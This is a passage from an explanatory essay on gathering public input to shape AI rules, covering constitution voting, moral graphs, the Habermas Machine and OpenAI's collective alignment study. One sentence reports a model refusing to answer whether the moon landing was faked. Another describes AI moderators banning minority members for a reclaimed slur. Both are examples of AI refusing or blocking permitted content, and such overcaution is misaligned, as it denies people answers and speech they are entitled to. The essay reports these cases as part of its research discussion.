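The second statement is less popular overall, but it is still included because few members of either group reject it. The method is close to Nash's product rule, with groups in place of individuals, so the experiment confirms Halpern and colleagues' point that rules come from combining preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because Huang and colleagues chose the method to limit the power of majorities. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5 percent of one group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the product would be 0.95 and the statement would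 easily be included. If the software had found three groups instead of two, a statement with 86 percent support in each would have scored 0.64 and missed the same cut-off.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

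These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle. Participants also voted on each statement separately, so they never said what the AI should do when two principles conflict, and that was left to the model.

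### Interviews and group statements

The Anthropic experiment produced statements such as "The AI should be fun". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that such statements are too vague to guide a chatbot. It defines a value as something a person looks for when making a choice, and not merely as a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, you need it to be open, but you value a place where the two of you can talk.

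They tested their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. A second chatbot interviewed each participant about how the first should respond, and tried to get past slogans to what the participant thought the first chatbot should pay attention to. Someone who began with "pro-choice" might end up wanting the chatbot to help the girl decide for herself. Someone who began with religious authority might want it to help her find people with more experience of life to talk to. A chatbot could do both, although the slogans conflict.

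Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", which links each value to the ones people thought wiser. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked near the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest.

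That is impressive agreement on such a subject. But the participants were judging a graph, and Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on it, so nobody knows whether they would have been as satisfied with a chatbot's actual answers. An interviewer that helps people put their values into words can also influence those values. The researchers also still have to combine different people's judgements about which values are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues say their approach is not well suited to situations where one side can win only if the other loses.

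*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built to help people agree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a social or political question. The system drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

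In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, but groups that only shared their opinions were not. Tessler and colleagues used a reward model to train the system to maximise the group's approval ratings. So the deliberation itself relied on a form of preference learning, with the usual risk that people approve of a statement because it is agreeable and vague. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such tools work.

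### What changed in deployed models

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the experiment closest to a commercial product. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review chatbot answers on sensitive subjects. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings. A separate OpenAI model ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

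The figure may be flattering, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how it read the rules. Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposals for new rules, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and says it is less likely to change its highest-level rules in response to public input. An internal review is sensible, partly because participants judged single conversations and could not see whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But the public was advising OpenAI rather than negotiating with it, since the company, like Chloe with her friend's flat, could do without an agreement.

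OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. It published the results before making the changes, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT behaved differently afterwards. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of public input.

Anthropic trained its two models for research, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken a principle about respecting disability rights from the public experiment and added it to Claude's constitution. The experiment therefore had a small effect on a deployed model, though Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to use.

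### Refusing a harmful wish without weighing it

Suppose the three housemates agree at the start of term that nobody may hold a party the night before someone else's exam. The AI can then rule out the party without knowing whether Chloe wants it for the music, for Ana's own good or out of spite. The AI can also ignore how many friends with a grudge against Ana move in, which it couldn't do when it gave their spite even a little weight.

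The rule limits the adding up of preferences but doesn't replace it, because the AI still has to choose between the quiet evening and poker. If it chooses by adding up scores, the result depends on whether Ben really means his 10, and the agreement about exams doesn't help the AI decide that.

A chatbot can treat harmful requests in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant might talk an angry person out of hurting someone and refuse a direct request to help. It would not have to weigh the angry person's satisfaction against the victim's pain, just as developers' rules against encouraging self-harm do not require it to measure how much a user wants to be hurt.

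A rule can also forbid things that do no harm. Suppose the party is for Chloe's thirtieth birthday and is worth 30 points to her. Ana's exam is now only a short quiz, so she gives the party 5 points, and Ben still gives it 5. The party's total is 40, compared with 14 for the quiet evening, but the rule forbids it. An exception for important occasions would mean weighing preferences again, which would give Chloe a reason to exaggerate hers. It would be better to let Ana waive the rule, since it exists to protect her. Online rules are harder to waive. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that ban members of a minority for using a slur that the minority has reclaimed.

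People can also vote for malicious rules. The majority in Williams's example, which despised a minority, could vote for a rule that excludes it. An AI that followed the rule would harm the minority without weighing its suffering. Multiplying the groups' levels of agreement would block the rule only if the software identified the minority as a separate group. Designers therefore have a good reason to include some protections that a vote cannot override, such as the basic human rights Gabriel suggests.
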